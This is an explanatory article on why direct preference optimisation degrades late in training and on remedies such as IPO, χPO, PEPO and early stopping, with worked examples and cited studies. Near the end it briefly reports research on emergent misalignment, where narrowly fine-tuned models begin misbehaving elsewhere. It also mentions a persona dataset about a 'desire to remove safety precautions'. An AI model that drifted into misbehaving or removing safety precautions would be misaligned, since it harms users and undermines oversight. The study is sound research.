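Comparing a pair's margin with the average can make its label look flipped even when the model agrees with it. Late in training, for example, the average margin might be 2, and a pair with a margin of 0.5 would look flipped. This may be why the flip weight averaged 0.27 when Cho and colleagues had flipped only 5% of labels. The weight rose to 0.47 when they flipped 30%, so it does respond to noise, but they warn against treating it as an audit of the dataset.

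All these methods rely partly on the model's own preferences to identify wrong labels. If the model has already learned to prefer long answers, a correct label favouring a short answer will look wrong. Cho and colleagues tested this risk by comparing the flip weight with an independent reward model's scores on pairs they had not altered. In 78% of comparisons, a pair whose label conflicted with the reward model's scores had a higher flip weight than a pair whose label matched them, where guessing would give 50%. The delayed start also matters a great deal. Without it and the check for a dominant weight, the average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than plain DPO. Correction seems to work only after the model has learned enough to recognise a bad label, which fits the idea that it learns general preferences first and errors later.

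### Whether to throw away the hard pairs

Pang and colleagues object to filtering because it discards useful material. They accept that near-ties are bad for DPO. When they trained separate models on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the results got worse as the score gaps shrank. But the chosen response in a near-tie may still be a good answer, and a model can learn from it by imitation. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from large gaps to small ones, applies DPO to most of them, and finishes with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the 7,387 closest pairs. A wrong label in these closest pairs is nearly harmless, because it hardly matters which of two about equally good responses the model imitates.

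An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with MixDPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 9.4% with plain DPO and 8.9% with a method that filters out difficult pairs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, MixDPO did worst, with 16.6% against 20.4% for DPO and 20.5% for filtering. When Pang and colleagues raised MixDPO's threshold so that all pairs with a gap below 1 went to supervised fine-tuning, its AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 6.5%, and with a threshold of 1.5 it fell to 3.8%. Many fairly close pairs evidently carry information about which response is better, and both supervised fine-tuning and filtering lose it.

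They argue that near-ties harm DPO because, when two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the one it should promote. This can happen even when the labels are correct.

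## The view that the objective goes wrong even with correct labels

Cleaner labels can't fully prevent over-optimisation if DPO can lower the probability of a correctly preferred response. Researchers who attribute the problem to the objective point to two faults that remain when every label is correct: the margin between preferred and rejected responses has no upper limit, and the loss doesn't account for responses outside the dataset.

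### A margin with no upper limit

Most preference datasets compare the same two responses only once. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects DPO. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. With many judgements of that pair, the margin that minimises DPO's loss is 1.39, but with a single judgement it is infinite, because the winner has won 100% of its comparisons. The model that minimises the loss then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta.

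The label in this example is correct because it agrees with the majority. Cleaning the data would not help and might hurt. When pairs share features, flipped labels counteract the margin's growth and keep it finite. If annotators always picked the better response, nothing would limit that growth.

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a toy problem with three responses and no prompt. The data contained one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to A at every beta they tried. They also found that a response with no wins ends up with a probability of zero. Most rejected responses in a real dataset have no wins, because each appears only once.

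In theory, RLHF has the same problem, since a reward model trained on these data should give infinite scores. Azar and colleagues think RLHF does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

In practice, though, training stops far short of an infinite margin. Under plain gradient descent, the margin on a single pair grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so reaching a margin of 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5. Beta still controls how far the model moves for a given margin. The argument proves that beta sets no final limit on that movement, but it does not establish how much harm a run of one or two epochs will do.

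### IPO's fixed target

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives every pair a finite target. It starts from the RLHF objective but uses a different reward: $w(y)$, the probability that response $y$ would beat a random response from the data source. This reward always lies between 0 and 1. The exact solution has the same form as before, so for the best model the gap

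$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

equals $\big(w(y_c) - w(y_r)\big)/\beta$. Nobody knows $w$, but Azar and colleagues prove that, on average over the data, the label can stand in for the difference: 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each pair then counts twice, once in each order. In one order the gap is $h$ and its target is $1/\beta$. In the other the gap is $-h$ and its target is 0. The average squared error is

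$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h - \tfrac1\beta\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is a constant, so training minimises $\big(h - 1/(2\beta)\big)^2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is a gap of 5 nats. If a pair's chosen response has gained 2 nats and its rejected response has lost 3, the pair is on target and its IPO gradient is zero. If the gap grows past 5, training reduces it.

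With IPO, beta affects where training ends. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one always wins, the model that minimises IPO's loss gives the winner a probability of 99.3% at beta = 0.1 and 62% at beta = 1, whereas DPO's gives it 100% in both cases.

The fixed target is a drawback because it is the same whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can even have an IPO loss of zero on a pair and still rank it the wrong way round. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 8 nats and the target is a shift of 5 nats towards the chosen one, a model that meets the target still favours the rejected response by 3 nats.

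In 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO generally kept models closer to the reference than DPO did at the same beta, and over-optimised less. Their 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model showed little or no decline across KL budgets. But the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately under IPO too, so an unlimited margin can't be the whole explanation.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

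IPO shares another weakness with DPO. Its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in a pair, so the loss does not change if both lose probability in the same proportion. It also doesn't matter to the loss which other responses gain that probability, as long as they are not in the data.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The third response never appears. If $m$ is the margin of the first response over the second, the mean loss is

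$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$, where it equals 0.693. If the reference model gives the first two responses equal probability, the trained model must do so too, but nothing else is fixed. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) give the minimum loss. So do (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), and in the limit the unseen response can take everything.

The example uses contradictory labels only to give the loss a minimum at a finite margin, and a single consistent pair leaves the same freedom. A more serious weakness is that the example shows what the loss permits but doesn't show what training does. A model that starts at the reference already has a margin of zero, so the average gradient is zero and training would not change the model.

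The tree experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows that training can move probability to unseen responses. At each step the model picks one of three branches, much as a language model picks its next token, and a complete path stands for a response. The dataset contained a single preference between two paths. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate the preferred path, then continued with DPO, IPO or SLiC, a related method whose loss on a pair is zero beyond a fixed margin. With all three methods, both paths in the pair became less likely and some paths outside the data gained substantial probability. Conflicting labels could not have caused this, because there was only one preference, and an unlimited margin was not essential, because IPO and SLiC failed too.

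Azar and colleagues' own theory has the same gap. They prove that IPO has a unique best model if the data source can produce every response that the reference model can. When it can't, they show that infinitely many models may share the lowest loss.

The freedom disappears with enough data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF if it has unlimited comparisons of the reference model's responses and the model is flexible enough to represent that optimum. So the objective is sound in the limit, and the problem comes from using it with limited data. They also construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce it to about $k \log d / n$. If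 5 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are $1{,}000/n$ and about $35/n$, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO can make both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, even though its gradient pushes the chosen one up and the rejected one down with equal weight. This can happen because a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so a step that suppresses one will affect others. If every response had its own separately adjustable score, the chosen one would always become more likely.

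Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small training step moves the parameters in the direction $g_c - g_r$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } \|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2.$$

Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, and suppose $\|g_c\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_r\|^2 = 4$ and $g_c\cdot g_r = 1.6$. A small step along $g_c - g_r$ then lowers the chosen log-probability by 0.6 and the rejected one by 2.4, in units of the step size. The gap grows by 1.8, so the loss improves even though both responses become less likely. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is larger. Unlikely text tends to have larger gradients, so the risk should increase as training pushes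 the rejected response down.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) give a related explanation in *3D-Properties*. They calculate gradients with respect to the probabilities themselves, and find that the gradient for the rejected response is larger than the gradient for the chosen one by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_c)/\pi_\theta(y_r)$. They conclude that DPO gradually turns into a method for suppressing rejected responses. The ratio alone can't make the chosen response less likely, because the two gradients are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities. The explanation also depends on their premise that the two responses share many tokens and patterns.

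Yan and colleagues tested this view with a small neural network, four prompts, ten responses and no labelling errors. Four responses served as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The eight responses in the data each started with a probability of 12%. At first the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later the chosen responses became less likely too, and the two unseen responses gained the lost probability. This closely resembles the late decline, even though the labels were perfect. However, the experiment was designed to exaggerate the effect, and the plots cover 2,000 epochs, far more than anyone would use for a language model. The effect was milder when the chosen and rejected responses were already likely under the starting model than when they started at 2%, which may help explain why DPO tends to work better on a model's own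 responses.

A falling probability is not always a bad sign. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses before DPO begins. If those responses resemble the reference model's own writing, the average of $\log \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over them is roughly

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

which can never be positive. The chosen responses must then become less likely on average as soon as the model changes at all. In their experiments, win rate rose at first while the chosen responses were becoming less likely, and declined only after they had fallen past a certain point.

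### Coverage

How much data is enough depends on coverage. Theorists measure it with a concentrability coefficient, which for a model $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Suppose 90% of the data's responses to a prompt are A and 10% are B. A model that always writes A has a coefficient of 1.1, and one that always writes B has a coefficient of 10. For a model that always writes something the data source produces once in a million responses, the coefficient is a million. The higher the coefficient, the more comparisons it takes to judge that model reliably.

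A training method has a single-policy guarantee if the amount of data it needs depends on the coefficient of one good model that the developer wants to match. The data then only needs to cover good answers well. With an all-policy guarantee, the amount depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce, so the dataset would have to include practically every response, even ones no sensible model would write. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee. If a dataset leaves out some responses, DPO may overestimate the reward of one of them, and it has no mechanism for discounting high estimates that rest on little evidence.

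*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer (reward 0.5) half the time, a filler answer (reward 0) 40% of the time, and two rare answers 5% of the time each, one excellent (reward 1) and one terrible (reward 0). With ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The setup fixes that one of the two is excellent, but the data then contain no evidence about which, and training may settle on the wrong one. If it does, at beta = 0.1 the DPO-trained model gives the terrible answer 94% of the time, and the average true reward falls from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.03. A larger beta helps, but even the best choice (about 0.55) raises the average only to 0.34.

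Huang and colleagues argue that such failures occur because the method uses the data badly, rather than because the data contain too little information. No method could identify the excellent answer here, but a cautious one could still do well by favouring the safe answer. Such a method follows the general principle of pessimism, which assumes that a response is about as bad as the data allow when there is little evidence about it.

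### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues build pessimism into DPO by changing one line. Let $\rho = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log\rho$. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) replaces it with

$$\beta\,(\rho + \log\rho)$$

and limits how large the margin can become, but otherwise keeps the same loss. The change has little effect on a response that has become much less likely, because the logarithm dominates there. For a response that has become much more likely, $\rho$ dominates. At beta = 0.1, a 148-fold increase in probability counts as a reward of 0.5 under DPO and 15.3 under χPO. The model can therefore fit the labels without raising any probability very far.

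The extra term comes from adding a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence from the reference model, to the RLHF objective. When the reference model itself produced the data, this divergence equals $(C(\pi)-1)/2$, so the penalty measures poor coverage. It stops any response's probability from growing by more than a factor of roughly $1 + R/\beta$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is roughly $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the two limits are 11 and about 22,000.

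The table shows the effect in the four-answer example, with beta = 0.1 and the same wrong guess about the rare answers.

| Model | Safe answer | Excellent answer | Terrible answer | Filler | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% | under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 0.2% | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen beta, χPO's shortfall against any target model $\pi^*$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/n}$. This single-policy guarantee also implies that χPO will not end up much worse than the reference model. The proof assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset, that the network can represent the ideal solution, and that implicit rewards are bounded. The ideal beta depends on quantities that are unknown in advance.

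They compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model on TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. At beta = 0.05, DPO's win rate was 55.8% after one epoch and 38.0% after four, while χPO's fell from 56.5% to 48.0%. At beta = 0.005, DPO's win rate was only 14.7% after one epoch and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed between 50.6% and 52.8%. So χPO was much less sensitive to a poor choice of beta, but at the more usual setting of 0.05 its win rate still fell, though more slowly than DPO's.

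### Adding a supervised loss or moving the reference

A simpler remedy is to keep the DPO loss and add supervised fine-tuning on a set of good responses, usually the chosen ones. The added loss rises as those responses become less probable, so it penalises lowering the probabilities of both members of a pair. In the three-response example, adding the log-probabilities of the first two responses to the objective leaves only one solution, (0.5, 0.5, 0).

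This method (DPO+SFT) also has a single-policy guarantee, but Huang and colleagues object that the proofs require the set of possible models to be convex. Roughly, this means that blending any two models training could produce must give another model training could produce, which is not true of neural networks. They show that without convexity, the guarantee fails in a variant of their four-answer example. This counterexample does not rule out DPO+SFT working reasonably well in practice.

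Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the reference model move during training. If the reference model comes to match the trained model, every margin returns to zero and every pair regains a gradient weight of one half. The algebra suggests that this helps by starting each stage of training with a reference model that behaves much like the current one, but that it also puts no fixed limit on the total distance from the original model. Barla and colleagues class TR-DPO and IPO as heuristics, which they say sometimes work well but come without a proof that they prevent over-optimisation.

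### PEPO: trusting only what several models agree on

χPO uses distance from the reference model as its measure of uncertainty, which makes sense only if that model wrote the data. Often it didn't. The responses in UltraFeedback came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, and developers can't look up the probabilities that a proprietary model gave to its responses. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation) for this situation. It estimates uncertainty from disagreement between several models and works as follows:

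1. Split the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train one model on each subset, using the DPO loss with a small constant added to the margin. The models share a frozen network and differ only in a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.
3. Score each response by the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, after a correction that puts their probabilities for that prompt on a common scale.
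4. Generate responses in proportion to these scores.

Suppose two models give three responses probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.05, 0.45). The lowest probabilities for each response are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, which become 83%, 8% and 8% after rescaling. Averaging the models would have given the second and third responses 25% each. If one model gives a response a high probability only because of a quirk in its subset of the data, the other models' lower probabilities should keep the combined probability low. Taking the minimum does not correct a bias in the whole dataset, such as a preference for long answers, since every subset will contain it.

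Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO without any assumption about which model wrote the responses. The proof covers only the tabular setting, where prompts and responses are finite in number and the model can set each probability separately. The bound on the required data also grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $10^{45}$ different responses, so the bound is too large to be a useful numerical estimate for language models. The theory's formula for the number of models to train also gives impractically large values. For one prompt, 20 responses and 95% confidence, it gives 32, but Barla and colleagues got the best results with 3 in a simulation with 20 responses, and they used 2 to 4 in their language-model experiments.

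Those experiments used UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the judge. The table gives each method's win rate at its best epoch, with standard errors.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

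PEPO's lead is well outside the standard errors, but these reflect only variation between prompts, because Barla and colleagues trained with a single random seed. A comparison at the best epoch also provides little evidence about over-optimisation, since it leaves out later training. Ensembles often beat single models for reasons other than pessimism, and the table includes no ensemble without it. The better evidence is that PEPO's win rate levelled off with further training when the ensemble was large enough, while plain DPO's dropped. Adding more models beyond that made the 7-billion-parameter results worse, because each model had less training data.

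A small simulation supports Barla and colleagues' explanation of why χPO did worse. When the reference model had produced the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. They then used a reference model that gave a poor response a probability of 99.95%, while the best response made up 93% of the responses in the data. χPO failed because it penalised the best response for being rare under the reference model, even though it was common in the data, while PEPO still found the best response.

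PEPO's main practical drawback is that generating responses is slow. The exact method draws a response from one model and accepts it with a chance equal to the lowest probability any model gives that response, divided by the probability the first model gives it. In the two-model example, it would accept 60% of draws. With language models, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training went on, and answering the 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about 80 hours on one A100 graphics processor. For most of their experiments, including the comparison in the table, Barla and colleagues therefore applied the lowest-probability rule to one token at a time, which cut the time to about 1.25 hours.

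The falling acceptance rate suggests that the individual models keep drifting apart, and that PEPO filters out the drift when it generates text but does not prevent it. One would expect this drift from a loss that leaves so much undetermined, but models that had each memorised different wrong labels would also drift apart. Because PEPO produces several sets of weights and a sampling rule instead of a single checkpoint, Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step of training.

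## The view that training should stop early

A model takes time to memorise wrong labels, and probability takes time to drift to responses outside the data. If the model learns most of what is useful before either process does much damage, a developer can avoid the damage by ending the run early or keeping an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which process would have caused it. The best theoretical support for this comes from research on label noise in ordinary classification.

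### Why a network learns shared patterns first

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a network with 4.8 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits after replacing some training labels with random ones. After 200 passes through the data, the network reproduced nearly all the corrupted labels and did poorly on new images. When they stopped training early, it did well on new images, and it gave the right digit for almost every training image even with half the labels corrupted.

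They then proved a similar result for a simpler network with one hidden layer, starting from random weights and trained on squared error. They assumed that the inputs fall into $K$ tight clusters, that all inputs in a cluster have the same true class, and that only a limited share of the labels in each cluster are wrong (up to a quarter, for two classes coded as −1 and 1). After a number of steps that grows at most in proportion to $K$, the network assigns every training input to its true class, even those with wrong labels.

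A second theorem explains why the network fits wrong labels later. To fit a wrong label, the network must give very different outputs for two nearly identical inputs, which requires its weights to move a long way. The minimum distance is proportional to the gap between the labels divided by the gap between the inputs.

An extension of the earlier politeness example shows why shared patterns come first. Take 100 pairs, 80 labelled correctly (+1) and 20 wrongly (−1), and suppose each pair also contains an odd phrase found in no other pair. The model has one weight for politeness and one for each odd phrase. All 100 pairs act on the politeness weight, but only one pair acts on each of the others, so under squared error the model learns the shared pattern 101 times as fast as the peculiarities. After training time $t$, its score for the polite response in a mislabelled pair is

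$$0.6\,(1-e^{-101t}) - 1.6\,(1-e^{-t}).$$

The 0.6 is the average label, and the −1.6 is the wrong label minus that average. The score reaches 0.52 by $t = 0.03$ and stays positive until $t = 0.47$. For most of the time up to then, the model ranks all 100 pairs correctly, including the 20 that annotators mislabelled, and it memorises the errors only later.

The proof by Li and colleagues also splits the network's remaining error into one part from the true labels and another from the corruption. The first part lies along a few strong directions, in which a small change of weights alters many outputs at once, so gradient descent removes it quickly, while the corruption lies along the many weak directions. They found the same structure in a real image classifier. For 10,000 pictures of planes and cars, only 10 to 20 directions were more than a tenth as strong as the strongest one.

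Errors in preference data may have a common cause, such as a liking for long answers. If so, they form a strong direction of their own and the model will learn them early. There is also some evidence that DPO can learn noisy labels first. Memorised errors do harm only if they involve features that also appear in new prompts. In the politeness example, the odd phrases never come up again, so the score on a new pair never falls.

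### The best step in a toy model

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derived a formula for that harm in linear regression. If training starts from zero weights and takes very small steps, the expected squared error of the weights is

$$\sum_i \Big[\, b_i^2\, e^{-2 s_i t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-e^{-s_i t})^2}{s_i} \Big].$$

The sum is over directions in the data. For direction $i$, $s_i$ measures how much the data vary along it and $b_i$ is the true weight. The label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, there are $n$ examples, and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps.

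A toy model needs only two directions. Along the first, the data vary a lot ($s = 1$) and the true weight is 1. Along the second they vary little ($s = 0.05$) and the true weight is 0, so anything the model learns there is error. With a suitable noise level, the excess error is

$$E(t) = e^{-2t} + 0.5\,\big(1-e^{-0.05t}\big)^2.$$

The first term is the part of the real pattern that the model has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has learned so far. (The noise along the first direction would add at most 0.025, and the toy model leaves it out.)

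| Training time $t$ | Pattern not yet learned | Noise learned | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.001 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.493 | 0.493 |

The error starts at 1, falls to about 0.012 near $t = 3$ and then climbs towards 0.5. Training helps at first because the first term is falling steeply while the second is still flat. By $t = 5$ the model has learned almost all of the pattern, and further training can only add noise. The best stopping point is therefore partway through the run. It does not need to be exact, since the error stays below 0.025 from $t = 2$ to $t = 5$.

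The amount of noise has little effect on the best stopping time. Cutting the noise term to a tenth moves that time only from about 2.9 to about 4. The difference between how fast the model learns the pattern and how fast it learns the noise matters much more. If it learned both equally fast, the lowest possible error would be 0.33, not much better than the 0.5 it ends with. Early stopping therefore works well only if the noise is slower to learn than the pattern.

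### The same argument with DPO's loss

Squared error has a finite minimum, so the damage in the toy model levels off. DPO uses the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied that loss in linear models with more parameters than examples. If a language model's log-probabilities were linear in its parameters, DPO would be exactly this kind of logistic regression, with the difference between the two responses' features as the input.

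If we assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry sigmoid formula, including its chance noise, then stopping training at the right time makes the excess loss on new data shrink to zero as the dataset grows. If training never stops, the loss on new data goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount.

Some of that increase is only overconfidence, which can raise the loss without changing any rankings. But Wu and colleagues also studied the error rate, and found a class of problems where any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to make few mistakes, while polynomially many are enough with early stopping.

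However, their stopping time depends on the true parameters, which nobody knows. The theorem proves that a good step exists but gives no method for finding it. The theorem also relies on noise. They point out that earlier analyses of the noiseless case imply no benefit from stopping early.

### Stopping as a limit on distance

Each training step moves the parameters only a little, so a short run can't end far from the reference model. Early stopping therefore acts much like a penalty on distance. Suppose a developer trained to the end but added

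$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\text{learning rate} \times \text{steps}},$$

to the loss, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any smooth convex loss, the changes in the parameters under the two methods differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and that one is between 0.59 and 3.41 times as long as the other. For linear regression, Ali and colleagues show that the early-stopped model's error is never more than 1.69 times that of the penalised one. In the toy model at $t = 3$, early stopping has learned 95% of the pattern and 14% of the noise. A penalty of strength 1/3 would allow 75% and 13%, so stopping does better in this case.

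These results are only a rough guide to language models, whose loss is not convex in the parameters. Distance between parameters is also not the same as KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected their gold score much as early stopping did. Limiting how far the parameters move is useful whether the labels or the objective caused the decline, because it slows both the memorising of labels and the drift towards unseen responses. An improvement from early stopping therefore does not show which was the cause.

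Since the penalty depends on the learning rate times the number of steps, a lower learning rate can substitute for a shorter run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning without preference pairs. It studies emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to misbehave elsewhere. In open models this usually developed late, after 75–100% of the task had been learned, and keeping an earlier checkpoint avoided it completely in 5 of 7 cases. Intermediate checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-4o were not available, so the researchers trained it at 0.03 times the normal learning rate. This avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the performance on the task.

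Most schedules also lower the learning rate during the run, so later steps have less effect. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an open language model, gives a DPO schedule of three epochs. The learning rate rises to $5\times10^{-7}$ over the first 10% of the steps and then falls linearly to zero. The first epoch accounts for 51% of the learning rate summed over all steps, the second for 37% and the third for only 12%. Such a schedule already includes a mild form of early stopping. A checkpoint saved after one epoch of it also differs from the result of a run planned for one epoch. With the same peak learning rate, the saved checkpoint has a summed learning rate about 1.5 times as large, and it has missed the final steps at a low learning rate.

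A short run with a small beta can stay as close to the reference model as a long run with a large beta. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient for each pair is proportional to beta, so a small beta makes the model change more slowly at first, although the model can move further from the reference in the end. But DPO runs commonly use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients to a roughly constant size and so cancels most of that slowdown. Early in the run, all pairs have a gradient weight near one half at any beta, and the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the model moves. Beta matters later, once the margins are large enough for the gradient weights to shrink.

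No single stopping point will be best for every task, because how far the model should move depends on what the developer wants from it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that different tasks peak at different amounts of preference training, and Olmo's developers tried several learning rates and dataset sizes to control that amount. In one comparison, DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7, but lowered its score on one of them, the instruction-following test IFEval, from 77.9 to 75.9.

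### Im and Li's theorem for noisy preference pairs

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), Im and Li analyse short training runs on noisy preference pairs directly. Their results cover DPO, IPO and SLiC, and they use two models of noise:

- An epsilon-mislabelled dataset has random flips at rate $\epsilon$.
- In an omega-uncertain dataset, the label favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big((r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\omega\big)$, so close pairs get more wrong labels than clear ones. At a reward lead of 2, raising $\omega$ from 1 (plain Bradley-Terry) to 4 lowers the better response's chance of winning from 88% to 62%.

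In the theory, the model reads a statement and gives a one-word answer, yes or no. The right answer depends on which of two groups the statement belongs to. The model's last hidden state represents each statement as a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and each group clusters around its own average direction. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. Training changes only the output layer.

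On the first step every margin is zero, so a mislabelled pair has the same gradient weight as a correct one. The step moves the model along the difference between the average statement labelled "yes" and the average statement labelled "no". Flipping a random fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels doesn't change the direction of this difference on average, but shrinks it to $1-2\epsilon$ of its size, so with 20% of labels flipped the model moves at 60% of the speed.

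Im and Li then restrict training to a period in which the direction can't change much. For DPO, the condition works out as

$$\text{learning rate} \times \text{steps} \;\le\; \frac{\sin\delta}{\beta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest angle by which the boundary between "yes" and "no" may turn. Within this period, and with $N$ pairs, the theorem tolerates flip rates up to

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

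and with high probability the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The flip rate does not appear in this bound, so within the tolerated range more flips do not weaken the guarantee. If one ignores the constant hidden in the $O$, tight clusters with $\gamma = 2$ allow 33% of labels to be wrong with 1,000 pairs and 48% with 100,000. At exactly 50% the labels carry no information, and the expected error is one half. The same results hold for omega-uncertain data with small corrections.

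The theorem's full conditions are much stricter than this summary suggests. The two groups must point at least 157 degrees apart, and the dataset must contain more than 26 billion pairs. The conditions also force $\delta$ below 0.01, which keeps every margin below 0.02. Such a margin would lower the loss only from 0.693 to 0.683, so the theorem strictly covers only the very start of training. It is more useful for explaining why flips do little harm at first than for its numbers.

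Im and Li tested the idea by fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions about personality, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. They used two behaviours from an Anthropic collection. Statements for and against a "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between parties that cannot communicate) were far apart in the model's hidden states, and those about a "desire to remove safety precautions" were closer together. Accuracy on new statements withstood more label flipping for the well-separated behaviour than for the other. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and tolerated more flips, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and tolerated fewer.

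These runs were very short. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024), Im and Li's earlier paper on the noise-free version of the theory, reports 1,000 statements for each behaviour. Training on 90% of them in batches of 100 for two epochs takes 18 steps.

The theorem and the experiment both measure accuracy on new pairs, where a pair counts as correct if its margin is positive. Neither measures the quality of generated text, which can fall while this accuracy rises. They also don't show that longer training is worse, because the proof covers only the early period and the experiment varied the flip rate but not the length of the run. Im and Li give good reasons to expect a short run to stay accurate despite many random flips, but a long run might too.

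### Averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one

Even if the best checkpoint comes before the end of training, the developer still has to find it. Barla and colleagues say that early stopping is not an option for DPO because nobody can monitor win rate during training, and held-out loss is a poor substitute. In their runs, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss had a worse win rate than a later one. Their conclusion is too strong, since a developer can save checkpoints and measure their win rates afterwards. But this takes time and money, and the checkpoints would have to be close together because win rate peaks after a quarter of an epoch in some runs.

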